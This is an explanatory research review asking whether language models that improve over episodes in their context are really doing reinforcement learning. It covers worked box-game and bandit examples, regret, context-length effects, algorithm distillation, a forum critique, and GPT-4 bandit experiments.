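# Does Improvement over More Episodes in Context Show That a Language Model Is Doing Reinforcement Learning?

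## What the improvement curve measures and what it is meant to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Usually it does this by changing its weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it does with a given input. Large language models also get their weights from training, but these weights normally stay fixed when the model is used. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that networks with fixed weights can still get better at a task when their input contains a record of their own earlier attempts and rewards. They mostly call this in-context reinforcement learning, or ICRL. Other researchers dispute the name because a score can rise over repeated attempts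 for reasons that have little to do with reward.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one game or one program submitted to a set of tests. In a bandit problem, where the agent picks among options with unknown payoffs, an episode is a single choice. A reward is a score for an action or a whole attempt, and an episode's return is the sum of its rewards. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π_θ(a | s, C), where θ stands for the weights, a for the action, s for the current situation and C for the context, which is everything else in the model's input. When θ is fixed, only C can carry information from one episode to the next. The length of C is limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

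In-context learning, the wider term, covers any change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its context, whoever supplies them, while the weights stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that gave ICRL its name, distinguishes between learning from a supplied prompt or demonstration and "incremental" in-context learning, in which the model learns from its own behaviour through trial and error. Only the incremental kind could be reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense.

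### The inference

An improvement curve plots a model's performance against the number of episodes in its context. The disputed inference is that if performance rises with more episodes while the weights stay fixed, the model is doing reinforcement learning as it runs. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) give the full argument in *Reward Is Enough*. They argue that the improvement can come only from the context, since the weights do not change, and that memorised tasks cannot explain it, since it also appears on tasks unlike those in pretraining. The "only plausible hypothesis", they write, seems to be that the network's forward pass (the computation that turns an input into an output) implements some reinforcement learning algorithm. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains the same argument against memorisation, and *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes performance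 as rising monotonically with context length so long as the context stays relevant. For classification tasks, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) conclude in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* that language models learn in context from external reward instead of labelled examples.

The survey by Moeini and colleagues makes the converse claim, that ICRL implies improvement with more context. This is safer than inferring reinforcement learning from a rising curve, which requires ruling out other explanations, and memorisation is only one of them. The premise about unfamiliar tasks also comes from a particular setting. Laskin's group chose the tasks on which it trained its small networks, so it knew which tasks were new. That is much harder to establish for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Song and colleagues, however, combine the curve with other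 signs, including a drop in performance when the rewards are missing, and call the whole a "duck test".

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Moeini and colleagues define reinforcement learning algorithms broadly, as learning algorithms for sequential decision problems, and explicitly include imitation learning. Under this definition, a model that imitates good attempts without ever using a reward could qualify. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), another survey, requires more than conditioning on a prompt. The context must contain evidence that helps the model make better decisions on the task at hand, but that evidence need not be a reward. The narrower claim, and the one worth testing, is that the model does inference-time reinforcement learning, meaning that it improves because it uses the rewards of its own past actions to choose better ones.

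### Ten boxes

The choice of what to plot matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. An agent plays ten episodes with ten closed boxes, one of which holds a prize. The prize is always in the same box, but the agent does not initially know which. In each episode it opens one box and gets a reward of 1 if it finds the prize and 0 otherwise.

An agent without memory picks at random and succeeds 10% of the time in every episode, so its improvement curve is flat. Its running maximum, the best score so far, still rises, averaging 10% after one episode, 19% after two and 27% after three. All ten attempts fail with probability 0.9^10 = 0.349, so after ten episodes the running maximum averages about 65%, even though the agent has learned nothing. Researchers call this Best-of-N, which means drawing N independent attempts and keeping the best.

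An agent that sees all its past attempts can avoid the boxes that failed and keep choosing the one that succeeded. In episode 1 it succeeds with probability 1/10. If it fails (probability 9/10), nine untried boxes remain, so episode 2 adds 9/10 × 1/9 = 1/10. Each later episode adds another 1/10 in the same way, so the agent's success rate rises steadily from 10% in episode 1 to 100% in episode 10.

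A running maximum can reach its highest possible value even if the agent makes no use of reward. For example, an agent might open ten boxes in random order, one per episode, without ever learning what was inside them. If one box holds a prize, the agent is equally likely to open it in any episode, so its success rate stays at 10%, but after ten episodes it has certainly opened the right box once.

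Comparison with independent attempts matters in practice. In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT 5.6 Sol rewrote formal descriptions of constraint problems, using validation feedback to diagnose and repair its drafts. The baseline drew five independent candidates from the same model and used the same tools to check them and select the best. The agent did not clearly improve more problem instances than the baseline.

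The 65% figure assumes independent attempts, but attempts within one context depend on earlier ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that having earlier attempts in the context makes small language model agents more likely to repeat them. In the box game, an agent that keeps reopening its first box stays at 10%, even when scored by the running maximum. A model that makes its attempts in sequence can therefore do worse than the same model sampled afresh each time, so a fair baseline needs fresh samples.

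### Regret, and why a learner levels off

A single number for the whole run avoids some of these traps. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, define in-context regret as

Reg_T = T·J* − E[G_1 + G_2 + … + G_T]

Here T is the number of episodes, J* is the best policy's expected return per episode, G_e is the return the agent collects in episode e, and E is the average over chance. In the box game the best policy opens the right box every time, so J* = 1. The agent without memory has a regret of 10 × 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 9. The agent with full memory has a regret of 10 − (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0) = 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

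No agent that starts out ignorant can get its regret below 4.5 here, because it has to find the right box and each failure rules out only one. The two agents differ in how their regret grows. After twenty episodes, the agent without memory has reached 18, while the one with full memory is still at 4.5.

The same agent shows why a plateau does not refute learning. From episode 10 on it succeeds every time, so its curve is flat because it cannot improve further. A plot of only episodes 11 to 20 would show two flat lines, one at 10% and one at 100%, so flatness alone would not distinguish them. Interpreting a plateau requires some idea of the highest achievable score, J*. This is known for a box game but not for an essay, so a flat curve for essay scores could mean that the model has reached its best or that it stopped learning early.

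### Episodes completed and episodes visible

The number of episodes a model has been through is not the same as the number in its context, and papers often plot one while discussing the other. The visible history is the set of past episodes in the context.

Suppose the box agent can see only its last three attempts. It chooses among ten boxes in episode 1, nine in episode 2, eight in episode 3, and seven from then on, because it can avoid only its three most recent failures. The chance that it has still not found the prize after ten episodes is 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × (6/7)^7 = 0.7 × 0.340 = 0.238, so its success rate is about 76%. If it can see only the last attempt, the chance of failure is 9/10 × (8/9)^9 = 0.9 × 0.346 = 0.312, and the success rate is about 69%. Since J* is 1, regret is the sum of the failure probabilities over the ten episodes.

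| Attempts in view | Success in episode 1 | Success in episode 10 | Running maximum after episode 10 | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% | 65% | 9.0 |
| Last one | 10% | 69% | 69% | 5.6 |
| Last three | 10% | 76% | 76% | 5.2 |
| All | 10% | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |

The agent with no memory and the agent with one attempt in view are 59 points apart on the score of the current attempt, but only four points apart on the running maximum. With 100 test problems, the standard error of each running maximum would be nearly five points, so a plot of it could easily fail to separate an agent that learns from one that does not.

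The agent with one attempt in view also improves, from 20% in episode 2 to 69% in episode 10, while its visible history stays the same length. A success stays in view because the agent repeats it, which puts a new copy in the visible history. So a curve that rises with episodes completed does not prove that the model benefits from a longer history.

Published experiments differ in how much of the earlier episodes they keep in context. Laskin and colleagues ran up to 1,000 test episodes, but the context held only a fixed number of the most recent steps. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026), the model made 50 attempts at each programming problem, but the prompt held at most ten of them, drawn at random once there were more. By the fiftieth attempt, any given earlier success had a 10 in 49 chance of being in the prompt. Lin and colleagues kept the complete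 record, so their models' 32,768-token window limited them to three episodes per game.

Context length can also differ between training and test. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares one model trained on sequences of 300 steps, about ten episodes, with another trained on 1,500 steps, about fifty. Both then ran for fifty episodes with the same rolling window of 1,500 steps. At episode 10, the model trained on shorter sequences had the higher return, 0.834 against 0.751. By episode 50, its return had fallen to 0.532, while the other model's had risen to 0.980. A test that stopped after ten episodes would therefore have favored the model that did worse at episode 50. That model's later drop reflects histories longer than any in its training.

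*From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) describes three tests that separate training length from test length. The first varies the test window for models trained at a single length, the second tests each model at its own training length, and the third tests all models at one common length. In the first test, with models trained at length 20, a window of 5 gave the highest mean return, 0.5194, against 0.4880 at the training length. The total number of interactions was fixed at 20,000, so a learner that updates once per window made 4,000 updates with a window of 5 and 1,000 with a window of 20. The higher return therefore doesn't show that less context is better.

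### Other ways to get a rising curve

At least four processes can produce an improvement curve that goes up, and they make different predictions when an experimenter interferes with the history. The table gives the prediction for each process acting alone. (A very long input can also lower performance simply by being long, whichever process is at work.)

| Process | Rewards reversed or randomised | Fewer past episodes visible | Same facts in another format |
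| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | No change: the current score is flat anyway | No change | No change |
| Copying earlier attempts | Little change | Little change while some attempts at the task remain | Gain shrinks if summaries replace the attempts themselves |
| Recognising the task | Little change | Little change once a few examples remain | Little change while the task stays recognisable |
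| Learning from reward | Gain disappears, or turns into a loss when reversed | Slower improvement | No change, if the model can read both formats equally well |

The box game shows why reversing the rewards is a severe test of learning from reward. When the labels are swapped, the prize reads 0 and an empty box reads 1. Nine times out of ten, the agent's first box is empty, so the agent takes it for a success and keeps reopening it. If the first box holds the prize, the agent switches to an empty one and stays there. Either way, it never succeeds from episode 2 on, which is worse than having no memory. With random labels, its success rate stays at 10%. Experimenters use the term reward ablation for removing, randomising or reversing the rewards while leaving the rest of the history unchanged.

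Copying predicts something else. Kwon and colleagues put the contrast in terms of what the model reproduces. If the model learns from reward, the reward attached to an attempt should govern how likely the model is to produce that attempt again. If it copies, showing an attempt should make it likelier whatever its reward. Copying gains nothing in the box game, where a random earlier box is as bad as a random new one. In programming or in a text-based game it might help, because even a failed attempt can contain valid commands or an answer of the right form. (When Kwon's group swapped the rewards, the curve rose almost unchanged.)

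Task recognition has been studied experimentally in ordinary in-context learning with labelled examples. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three model families on 16 classification datasets, using correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary symbols whose meaning changed from prompt to prompt. With random labels, a model can only recognise the kind of task, such as sentiment classification, and fall back on what it learned in pretraining. With arbitrary symbols, it has to learn the mapping from the examples. Accuracy with random labels was well above chance after eight examples, even in the smallest models, and then stayed largely flat with more examples. With arbitrary symbols, the larger models kept improving up to 32 examples.

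So if a model were only recognizing the task, its performance should jump early and then improve little. A long, steady rise is evidence that recognition is not the whole explanation. Pan and colleagues caution, however, that a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to some concept from pretraining, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. They also note that with correct labels, recognition and learning operate at once. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) associates the two processes with different attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier text it draws on.

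One version of recognition does use rewards, which makes the distinctions in the table less clear. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis about early systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network uses the history to identify which training task the new one resembles, then acts as if it were that task. If the prize was only ever in box 3 or box 7 during training, an agent that opens box 3, gets nothing and goes straight to box 7 has used a reward to choose a better action, but it has not learned how to search. Reversing the rewards would ruin the performance of both this agent and a general learner, so reward ablation cannot distinguish them, but putting the prize in box 5 would.

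Any edit to a prompt may change what a model does, and so may chance in sampling, so experiments that alter the history need to control for both. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) does this with a language model that adjusts another neural network over several rounds, with its earlier validation scores in the prompt. It compares three conditions: sampling again from an identical prompt, writing the same scores in different characters, and assigning the scores to the wrong attempts. Changing the notation changed the model's next action no more than resampling did (95% interval −0.006 to +0.005 on the paper's distance measure). Reassigning the scores changed it more than the new notation did, by +0.073 to +0.108, even though the notation edit altered more of the prompt. This is decent evidence that the model used which score belonged to which attempt, but whether its next action was any better has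 to be measured separately.

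## Algorithm distillation: improvement that needs a context spanning several episodes

Most tests of in-context reinforcement learning look for improvement in a language model trained for something else. Algorithm distillation, introduced by Laskin and colleagues in 2022, trains a network to improve in context. The researchers trained a small transformer (the kind of network used in language models) to imitate records of other agents learning by trial and error, then tested whether it improved on new tasks in the same way. Because they controlled the training data, the tasks and the context length, improvement over episodes is easier to interpret here than in almost any other test.

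RL², which Duan and colleagues published in 2016, is a predecessor of algorithm distillation. It uses reinforcement learning to train a network with memory to maximise reward over several episodes of the same task. The network therefore has to interact with its environment throughout training, whereas algorithm distillation needs only stored records. Laskin's group trained RL² for a billion steps and used its final performance as an approximate upper bound for their own method.

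### From learning histories to a frozen network

The first step is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and save every observation, action and reward, from the first episode to the last. This record is called a learning history. For the grid tasks described below, the group collected 2,000 histories with A3C, which trains many copies of an agent (here 100) in parallel. For a 3D maze, it collected 4,000 with a parallel version of DQN, another algorithm. For a bandit problem, it used UCB, a classic rule that favours options with a high average payoff or few previous tries.

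Next, the group cut stretches of fixed length from these histories, long enough to cover more than one episode, and trained the transformer to predict each action from what came before it. The training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t^(n) | h_{t−1}^(n), o_t^(n))

Here n indexes the tasks and t indexes the steps, a_t is the action the recorded agent took, o_t is what it observed, and h_{t−1} is the history through the previous step, including rewards. P_θ is the probability the transformer assigns to the recorded action. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. The loss has no term for earning reward, and rewards enter only as part of the input.

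Finally, the group froze the weights and started the transformer on a new task with an empty context. The context then filled with the transformer's own actions and the observations and rewards that followed.

Imitation can lead to improvement because the recorded agents were improving. Suppose a stretch of history shows an agent wandering around a room and reaching a reward once, in the upper left corner. In the episodes that follow, the agent heads for that corner more often. A transformer will get these later actions wrong if it predicts an average agent's behaviour or more of the behaviour already in its context. To lower its loss further, it has to predict a policy somewhat better than the one in its context, and it can use the rewards to infer how the policy will change. It has to do this only if the stretch is long enough for the change to be visible. Over ten steps, the recorded agent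 hardly changes, so copying its earlier behaviour works well.

### Tasks where the reward reveals the goal

| Task | What the agent must find | One episode | Test run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | The options that pay, among 10 | 1 choice | 100 choices |
| Dark Room | One cell in a 9×9 grid | 20 steps | 1,000 episodes |
| Dark Key-to-Door | A key, then a door, in a 9×9 grid | 50 steps | 1,000 episodes |
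| Watermaze | A hidden platform in a 3D maze | 50 steps | 160 episodes |

In the two dark tasks, the agent observes only its own position. Dark Room gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the goal, and a harder version on a 17×17 grid gives the reward only once. Dark Key-to-Door rewards the agent once for the key and once for the door. The key and the door can each be in 81 places, which makes 81² = 6,561 variants, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent sees images and the platform can be anywhere, so the number of variants is unlimited.

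These choices rule out two of the rival explanations for a rising curve. The network cannot recognise the task from its first observations, because every Dark Room looks the same until the agent receives a reward. Copying earlier attempts regardless of their reward also brings it no closer to the goal. So if the curve rises in the dark tasks, the network must be getting information from the rewards. The evidence from Watermaze is less clear, because the platform rises once the agent finds it, and the images may show this too.

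The curve rose in every task. Laskin and colleagues trained the transformer five times and tested each version 20 times, for 100 test runs per task. The transformer's final performance matched that of RL² in the dark tasks and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

As a control, the group trained the same transformer, with the same multi-episode context, on the behaviour of agents that had already mastered their tasks. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or fell. In Dark Key-to-Door it rose slightly, which the group attributed to random starting positions that sometimes placed the agent near the key. Improvement therefore requires both a long context and training data that contains search and failure.

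The bandit experiment tested whether the network had only learned where rewards usually are. The odd-numbered options were better 95% of the time in training, and this was reversed at test. The distilled network did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and the expert-trained control did much worse. The change resembles moving the prize in the ten-box game to a box that never held it in training, but it is milder because the even-numbered options were better 5% of the time in training.

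Learning on test tasks depended heavily on the number of training tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 variants showed no learning on test tasks. Those trained on 37, 75 or 151 learned slightly in 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best. Most test variants were new even to the best networks, but the key and door positions were familiar. If the variants are a random sample, a set of 1,212 puts the key in each cell about 15 times on average, while a set of 18 leaves about 80% of the cells without a key. The networks may therefore have generalised to new pairs of familiar positions.

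Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, later rebuilt algorithm distillation as a baseline and tested it in Dark Room only on goals left out of training. With 60 of the 80 goals in training, it could reach the best performance on the other 20, but only after they searched more than 400 combinations of training settings. No method they tried generalised from only 10 training goals.

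### How much history has to be in view

The context-size experiment is the main evidence that the improvement comes from earlier episodes. Laskin and colleagues trained several transformers with different context lengths and compared how they improved. Learning first appeared when the context was about one episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. Their explanation is that a network with a one-episode context starts each new episode with most of the previous one still in its context.

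This experiment was run in Dark Room according to the paper's text, but in Dark Key-to-Door according to the plot's caption. Two to four episodes would be 40 to 80 steps in Dark Room and 100 to 200 in Dark Key-to-Door.

The comparison also trained a separate transformer for each context length, rather than showing one model more or less of its past. A short context therefore limited both what a transformer could learn from the histories and what it could see at test. A transformer with a ten-step context could produce the same flat curve either because the reward had dropped out of its context or because it had not learned to improve from ten-step stretches of history.

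At test, once the context is full, each new step pushes out the oldest. The same paper's attention maps, which show the earlier steps a network draws on, come from a context that holds 200 steps, or four episodes of 50. A network with that context would begin its thousandth episode after 49,950 steps but could see only the last 200. What it found out in episode 5 can influence episode 500 only through its behaviour in between. Once it has found the goal, it goes back there, and each visit adds a new reward to the context, as with the box-opening agent that saw only its last attempt.

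A slow rise over hundreds of episodes can therefore come from very fast learning. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of finding the goal in each episode and, once it has found it, goes straight there every time. Every run then contains a single jump from failure to success. The average success rate over many runs is 1 − 0.98^n after n episodes, or 18% after 10 episodes, 64% after 50 and 87% after 100. The plot looks like gradual learning, although each agent learned all it needed in one episode. Laskin's group published averages over 100 runs, which can't show whether each run jumped or improved gradually, but plots of single runs could.

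The same agent would also need about one episode of context. The key in Dark Key-to-Door gives a reward only once per episode, so when the agent has to find the key again, its last reward for it is roughly one episode back. If the queue is much shorter than that, the reward has already dropped out. With one episode of context, the agent can repeat a success but loses the key's location after a single failure, while with four it can fail three times in a row and still have the location in its queue. We would therefore expect a very simple rule to produce the result of the context-size experiment, so that result can't show whether the network learned anything more elaborate.

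### Search until rewarded, then repeat

*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this simple rule is the most likely explanation of the results. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal. Once the context contains a reward, that position is known, and the network needs no general method for planning or for balancing exploration against exploitation. It can wander until it finds a reward and then return to the same place. The critic suspects that the networks learned roughly this, with a few refinements, such as acting clumsily when the earlier actions in the context look clumsy, or trying another part of the room after a failed episode.

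The critic does not think the expert-trained control is evidence against this. Its training data contained only successes, so the rewards carried no information and the network had no examples of searching to learn from. The network probably picks a position and keeps going there whether or not it receives a reward.

Several replies pressed the critic on whether this explains everything:

- One reader accepted that the tasks were narrow but thought the important question was how well transformers could learn in context after broader training, which later work would have to answer.
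- Another asked about Watermaze, which looks considerably harder. The answer was a guess, based on comparing the plots, that its context held only one or two episodes, so the same shortcut might work there.
- The reader who asked about Watermaze also wondered why a network trained to imitate whole learning histories is so bad at imitating the bad parts. It should improve as slowly as the agents it copies, but it improves much faster.

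Laskin and colleagues explain this by pointing out that each A3C history comes from one of 100 copies that learn together, so it shows improvement that draws on the experience of all of them. The transformer reproduces that pace of improvement with only one agent's experience. They got a similar effect without parallel copies. They ran A3C on 2,048 variants of Dark Key-to-Door for 2,000 episodes each, kept every tenth episode, and trained a transformer on the shortened histories. This transformer learned much faster than A3C had. How fast a transformer improves at test therefore depends on how the experimenters prepared the training histories, as well as on the algorithm that produced them.

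I think the narrow claim holds despite the objection. An agent that searches until it gets a reward and then returns to the same place uses the rewards of its own actions to choose better actions, as the box-opening agent does. The critic disputes the broader claim that the network learned a general algorithm, and reversing the rewards could not settle whether it did.

Noisy payoffs are a better test. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) used bandits in which each option has an average payoff between 0 and 1, and individual payoffs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. An agent that stuck with the first option to pay anything above zero would average about 0.54, hardly better than the 0.50 from choosing at random. The distilled transformers performed about as well as UCB, the algorithm whose histories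 they were trained on. Matching UCB requires comparing options over several tries, so algorithm distillation can produce more than search and repetition, at least in bandits.

The critic proposed a harder test, in which a network trained on Dark Room would have to learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys and unlocking boxes. Success would be strong evidence of a fairly general algorithm. Laskin's and Ma's groups trained and tested each network within one family of tasks, so they did not run this test.

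Ma's group also derived what a perfect imitator would do. If x is the history in view and M a possible task, its policy is

π*(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P_source(a | x, M)

In words, the imitator estimates how probable each task is, given the history, and acts as the recorded algorithm would in those tasks. In Dark Room, a single reward shifts nearly all the probability to one cell. Little then remains to be learned, so "search until rewarded, then repeat" is close to the best any imitator could do. The critic's rule and the group's learned algorithm therefore produce much the same behavior in Dark Room, and only tasks with more to learn could distinguish them.

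The derivation omits the case where the imitator's context contains everything the recorded algorithm based its action on. The action then depends only on that history, and the task drops out of the sum. Inferring the task therefore helps only when the context lacks some of this information. In algorithm distillation it usually does, because the training sequences begin in the middle of a run and because the copies of the agent in A3C also learn from experience that their own records don't contain.

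For their 3D tasks, Zisman and colleagues generated the training records with a program that already knew the goal, rather than with a reinforcement learning algorithm. They made the program act with less and less random noise, so that its records looked like learning. Transformers trained on these records still improved in context, and an enhanced version came close to the best possible performance in the 3D Dark Room. A network can therefore learn to improve in context from records that contain no actual learning.

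The enhancement is a layer that finds earlier points in the context where the same short sequence occurred and directs the network to what followed. This gives the network a built-in way to look up what happened the last time it was in the same situation. With this layer, the network came close to the best performance in Dark Key-to-Door after training on 100 goals, and the group calculates that it needed up to 27 times less data than the original method. The large benefit from looking up past situations fits the critic's account, though a more general learner would also need such a lookup.

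### Longer contexts and longer runs

In a further reply in the LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that learning from a short context works when one success reveals everything the agent needs. In a large environment with random events, however, the agent has to estimate how the environment behaves from many observations, which keep dropping out of the context. About two years later, the commenter still expected capabilities learned from context to be "a rounding error" compared with those from training.

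Ma and colleagues directly tested the effect of a short memory. Their agents made 50 choices in a bandit problem, then were interrupted by a series of random actions that earned no reward, and then made 50 more choices in the same problem. After a 50-step interruption, a transformer with a 50-step context no longer had any of its earlier choices in context and had to explore again. A transformer with a 300-step context still performed well after the same interruption. Training reduced its regret over the 100 choices outside the interruption from about 33 to 6.9.

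When the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, however, the long-context transformer did much worse, even though the entire history still fit in its context. So a network can fail to use a reward that is in its context. The transformer's training runs had all been 150 steps long, which may explain the drop. The network marks each position in its context with a learned vector, and the vectors for positions beyond that length had probably received no training.

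Ma's group then added a second transformer that compresses older steps into a few learned vectors. In Dark Room, the new system had at most 25 raw steps in context, just over one episode, plus 15 of these vectors. It outperformed ordinary algorithm distillation with 80 raw steps, or four episodes, in context. In the interrupted bandit, it performed about as well as UCB with interruptions of 100 and 200 steps. The need for two to four episodes of context therefore applies to networks that have no memory besides the raw record. In Dark Room, the main thing to remember is which of 81 cells holds the goal, which takes less than seven bits. The training histories for Dark Room covered 50 episodes per agent. Versions with different compressors all improved as experience accumulated, and the best one's lead became clearer after episode 50, so performance did not collapse beyond the training length.

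A longer context can also help a network predict its environment. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025) describes a transformer with a 1,000-step context that predicts the next observation and reward in a reaching task. Its predictions on new tasks became more accurate with more context. However, the histories came from the recorded algorithm, and an agent is easier to predict once it has settled into a routine. Some of the gain may therefore come from later steps being easier to predict.

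The clearest failure comes from a cooperative cooking game. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded agents learning to play with 80 different partners and trained transformers on about 150 million steps of these histories. They then paired the transformers with a new kind of partner that followed hand-written rules. In this game, an agent has to work out how its partner behaves, and there is no single rewarded spot to return to. Almost all the curves were flat over 100 episodes. In kitchens seen in training, algorithm distillation averaged a return of 8.1, against 7.4 for random actions. The decision-pretrained transformer also averaged 7.4. This related method, from Lee, Xie and colleagues' *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, learns to predict the best action instead of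 the next recorded one.

Some of these flat curves are weak evidence about learning, because there was hardly any room to improve. With the most self-sufficient partners, algorithm distillation scored 40 in four of the six kitchens, about the final score in the training histories, while random actions scored between 35 and 40. Two wider kitchens are more informative. Algorithm distillation averaged −7.9 in one, compared with 0 for random actions, and 5.5 in the other, compared with 0.2. Jing and colleagues varied the context in these two kitchens from 250 to 2,000 steps (2.5 to 20 episodes) and found no consistent gain from longer contexts. Contexts of up to 10,000 steps, enough for all 100 episodes, helped somewhat in selected settings.

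The group attributes the failure to the methods themselves, since it persisted with new partners of the kind used in training, with a recurrent network, and with an objective that maximised reward directly. The curves also stayed flat across three combinations of network size and training length. That is a small search for a method this sensitive to its settings. Zisman's group needed more than 400 combinations to get the best results from algorithm distillation in Dark Room, a far simpler task, so better-tuned training might still produce a rising curve in the cooking game.

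## Bandit problems: how the format of the history changes the result

The networks in algorithm distillation always receive their history in the format they were trained on. With a general-purpose language model, the experimenter must choose how to write past attempts into the prompt, and that choice can change the result. Bandit problems are the simplest example.

A multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and its options are called arms. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average, and the agent sees only the reward from the arm it pulls. It has to balance exploration (trying arms it knows little about) against exploitation (pulling the arm that has given the best rewards so far). Bandits suit this question because each episode takes only one short line of text, so a hundred easily fit in the context. The experimenter also knows the best achievable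 average, and theorists have found rules whose regret is close to the lowest possible.

One of these is UCB (short for upper confidence bound), the rule behind the bandit histories in algorithm distillation. Before each pull it gives every arm a a score,

U(a) = μ̂(a) + α·√(ln t / N(a))

and pulls the arm with the highest. Here μ̂(a) is the arm's average payoff so far, N(a) is how often the agent has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls, and α controls how much the rule explores. The second term, called the exploration bonus, is large for an arm with few pulls and shrinks as pulls accumulate.

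Suppose three buttons pay 0 or 1, and an agent has pressed them ten times. With α = 1, the scores are:

| Button | Presses | Average | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | 6 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Green | 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Red | 1 | 0.00 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

UCB presses red, even though it has the worst average, because a single failure is weak evidence. If red fails again, its score falls to 1.09 and UCB goes back to blue, whose score is now 1.30. A greedy rule, which always picks the highest average, would press blue and never try red again.

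### GPT-4 and the five buttons

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a bandit with five buttons. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the other four each did so with probability 0.4. Most runs lasted 100 presses.

The group varied five features of the prompt, each with two options, which makes 32 designs. The model either pressed buttons or picked advertisements. The wording was neutral or hinted at exploration, for example by calling the model a bandit algorithm. The history was a raw list of choices and rewards, or a summary of how often each option was chosen and its average reward. The model answered with one choice or with a probability for each option, and it either answered at once or reasoned first. GPT-4 was expensive, so the group ran it in only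 ten representative configurations in the main test, ten times each.

Total reward over 100 presses is too noisy to distinguish good methods from bad ones in so few runs, so the group looked for two kinds of failure. In a suffix failure, the model never presses the best button in the second half of the run. In a uniform-like failure, it keeps pressing all the buttons about equally often. The group measured this as five times the least-used button's share of presses, so 1 means perfectly even use.

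The greedy rule starts by pressing each button once. If the best button fails (probability 0.4) and at least one other succeeds (probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87), the best button's average stays at zero and the rule never returns to it. This alone causes suffix failures in 0.4 × 0.87 = 35% of runs, and the group's simulations had them in 48%. Yet the greedy rule uses the rewards in every choice after those first presses, so a curve that goes flat below the optimum can't show that an agent ignores its rewards.

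The table compares four of the GPT-4 configurations with standard rules. Thompson sampling, another near-optimal rule, randomly draws a plausible average reward for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. On the reward scale, 0 is the expected result of never pulling the best arm and 1 is the expected result of always pulling it.

| Method | Suffix failures | Evenness | Presses of the button with the best average so far | Median reward |
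| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, raw list | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, summary, hint and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4, the same with a second reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 0.47 |

Only the last configuration succeeded. Two others also had no suffix failures, but they kept pressing the buttons almost equally often until the end. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still.

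The successful configuration earned the lowest reward of these four over 100 presses because it was still exploring, while many of the failing runs found the best button early and stayed on it. In a longer test of 500 presses, more than 60% of the plain raw-list version's 20 runs ended in suffix failure, and its reward fell well below that of the standard rules.

The summary alone did not prevent failure, but it raised the share of GPT-4's presses that went to the button with the best average so far from 52% to 99%. Because these runs had different histories, the group also gave GPT-3.5 fixed histories of 30 presses, using 50 histories from each of three sources, and asked for one choice per history. GPT-3.5 picked a button with the best average 34% to 50% of the time with raw lists, depending on the source, and 82% to 94% of the time with summaries. In full runs, however, the summary increased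 GPT-3.5's suffix failures from 10 in 20 to 17 in 20, probably because it removed a problem with counting and averaging, leaving a nearly greedy agent that got stuck even more often.

Krishnamurthy's group also tested the effect of format alone by replacing the summary in the successful configuration with a raw list and running each version 40 times for 200 presses. Suffix failures occurred in five runs (12%) with the raw list and one (3%) with the summary. The group calls this fundamentally different behaviour, but by an exact test a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five. The raw list also had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54. This comparison is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary.

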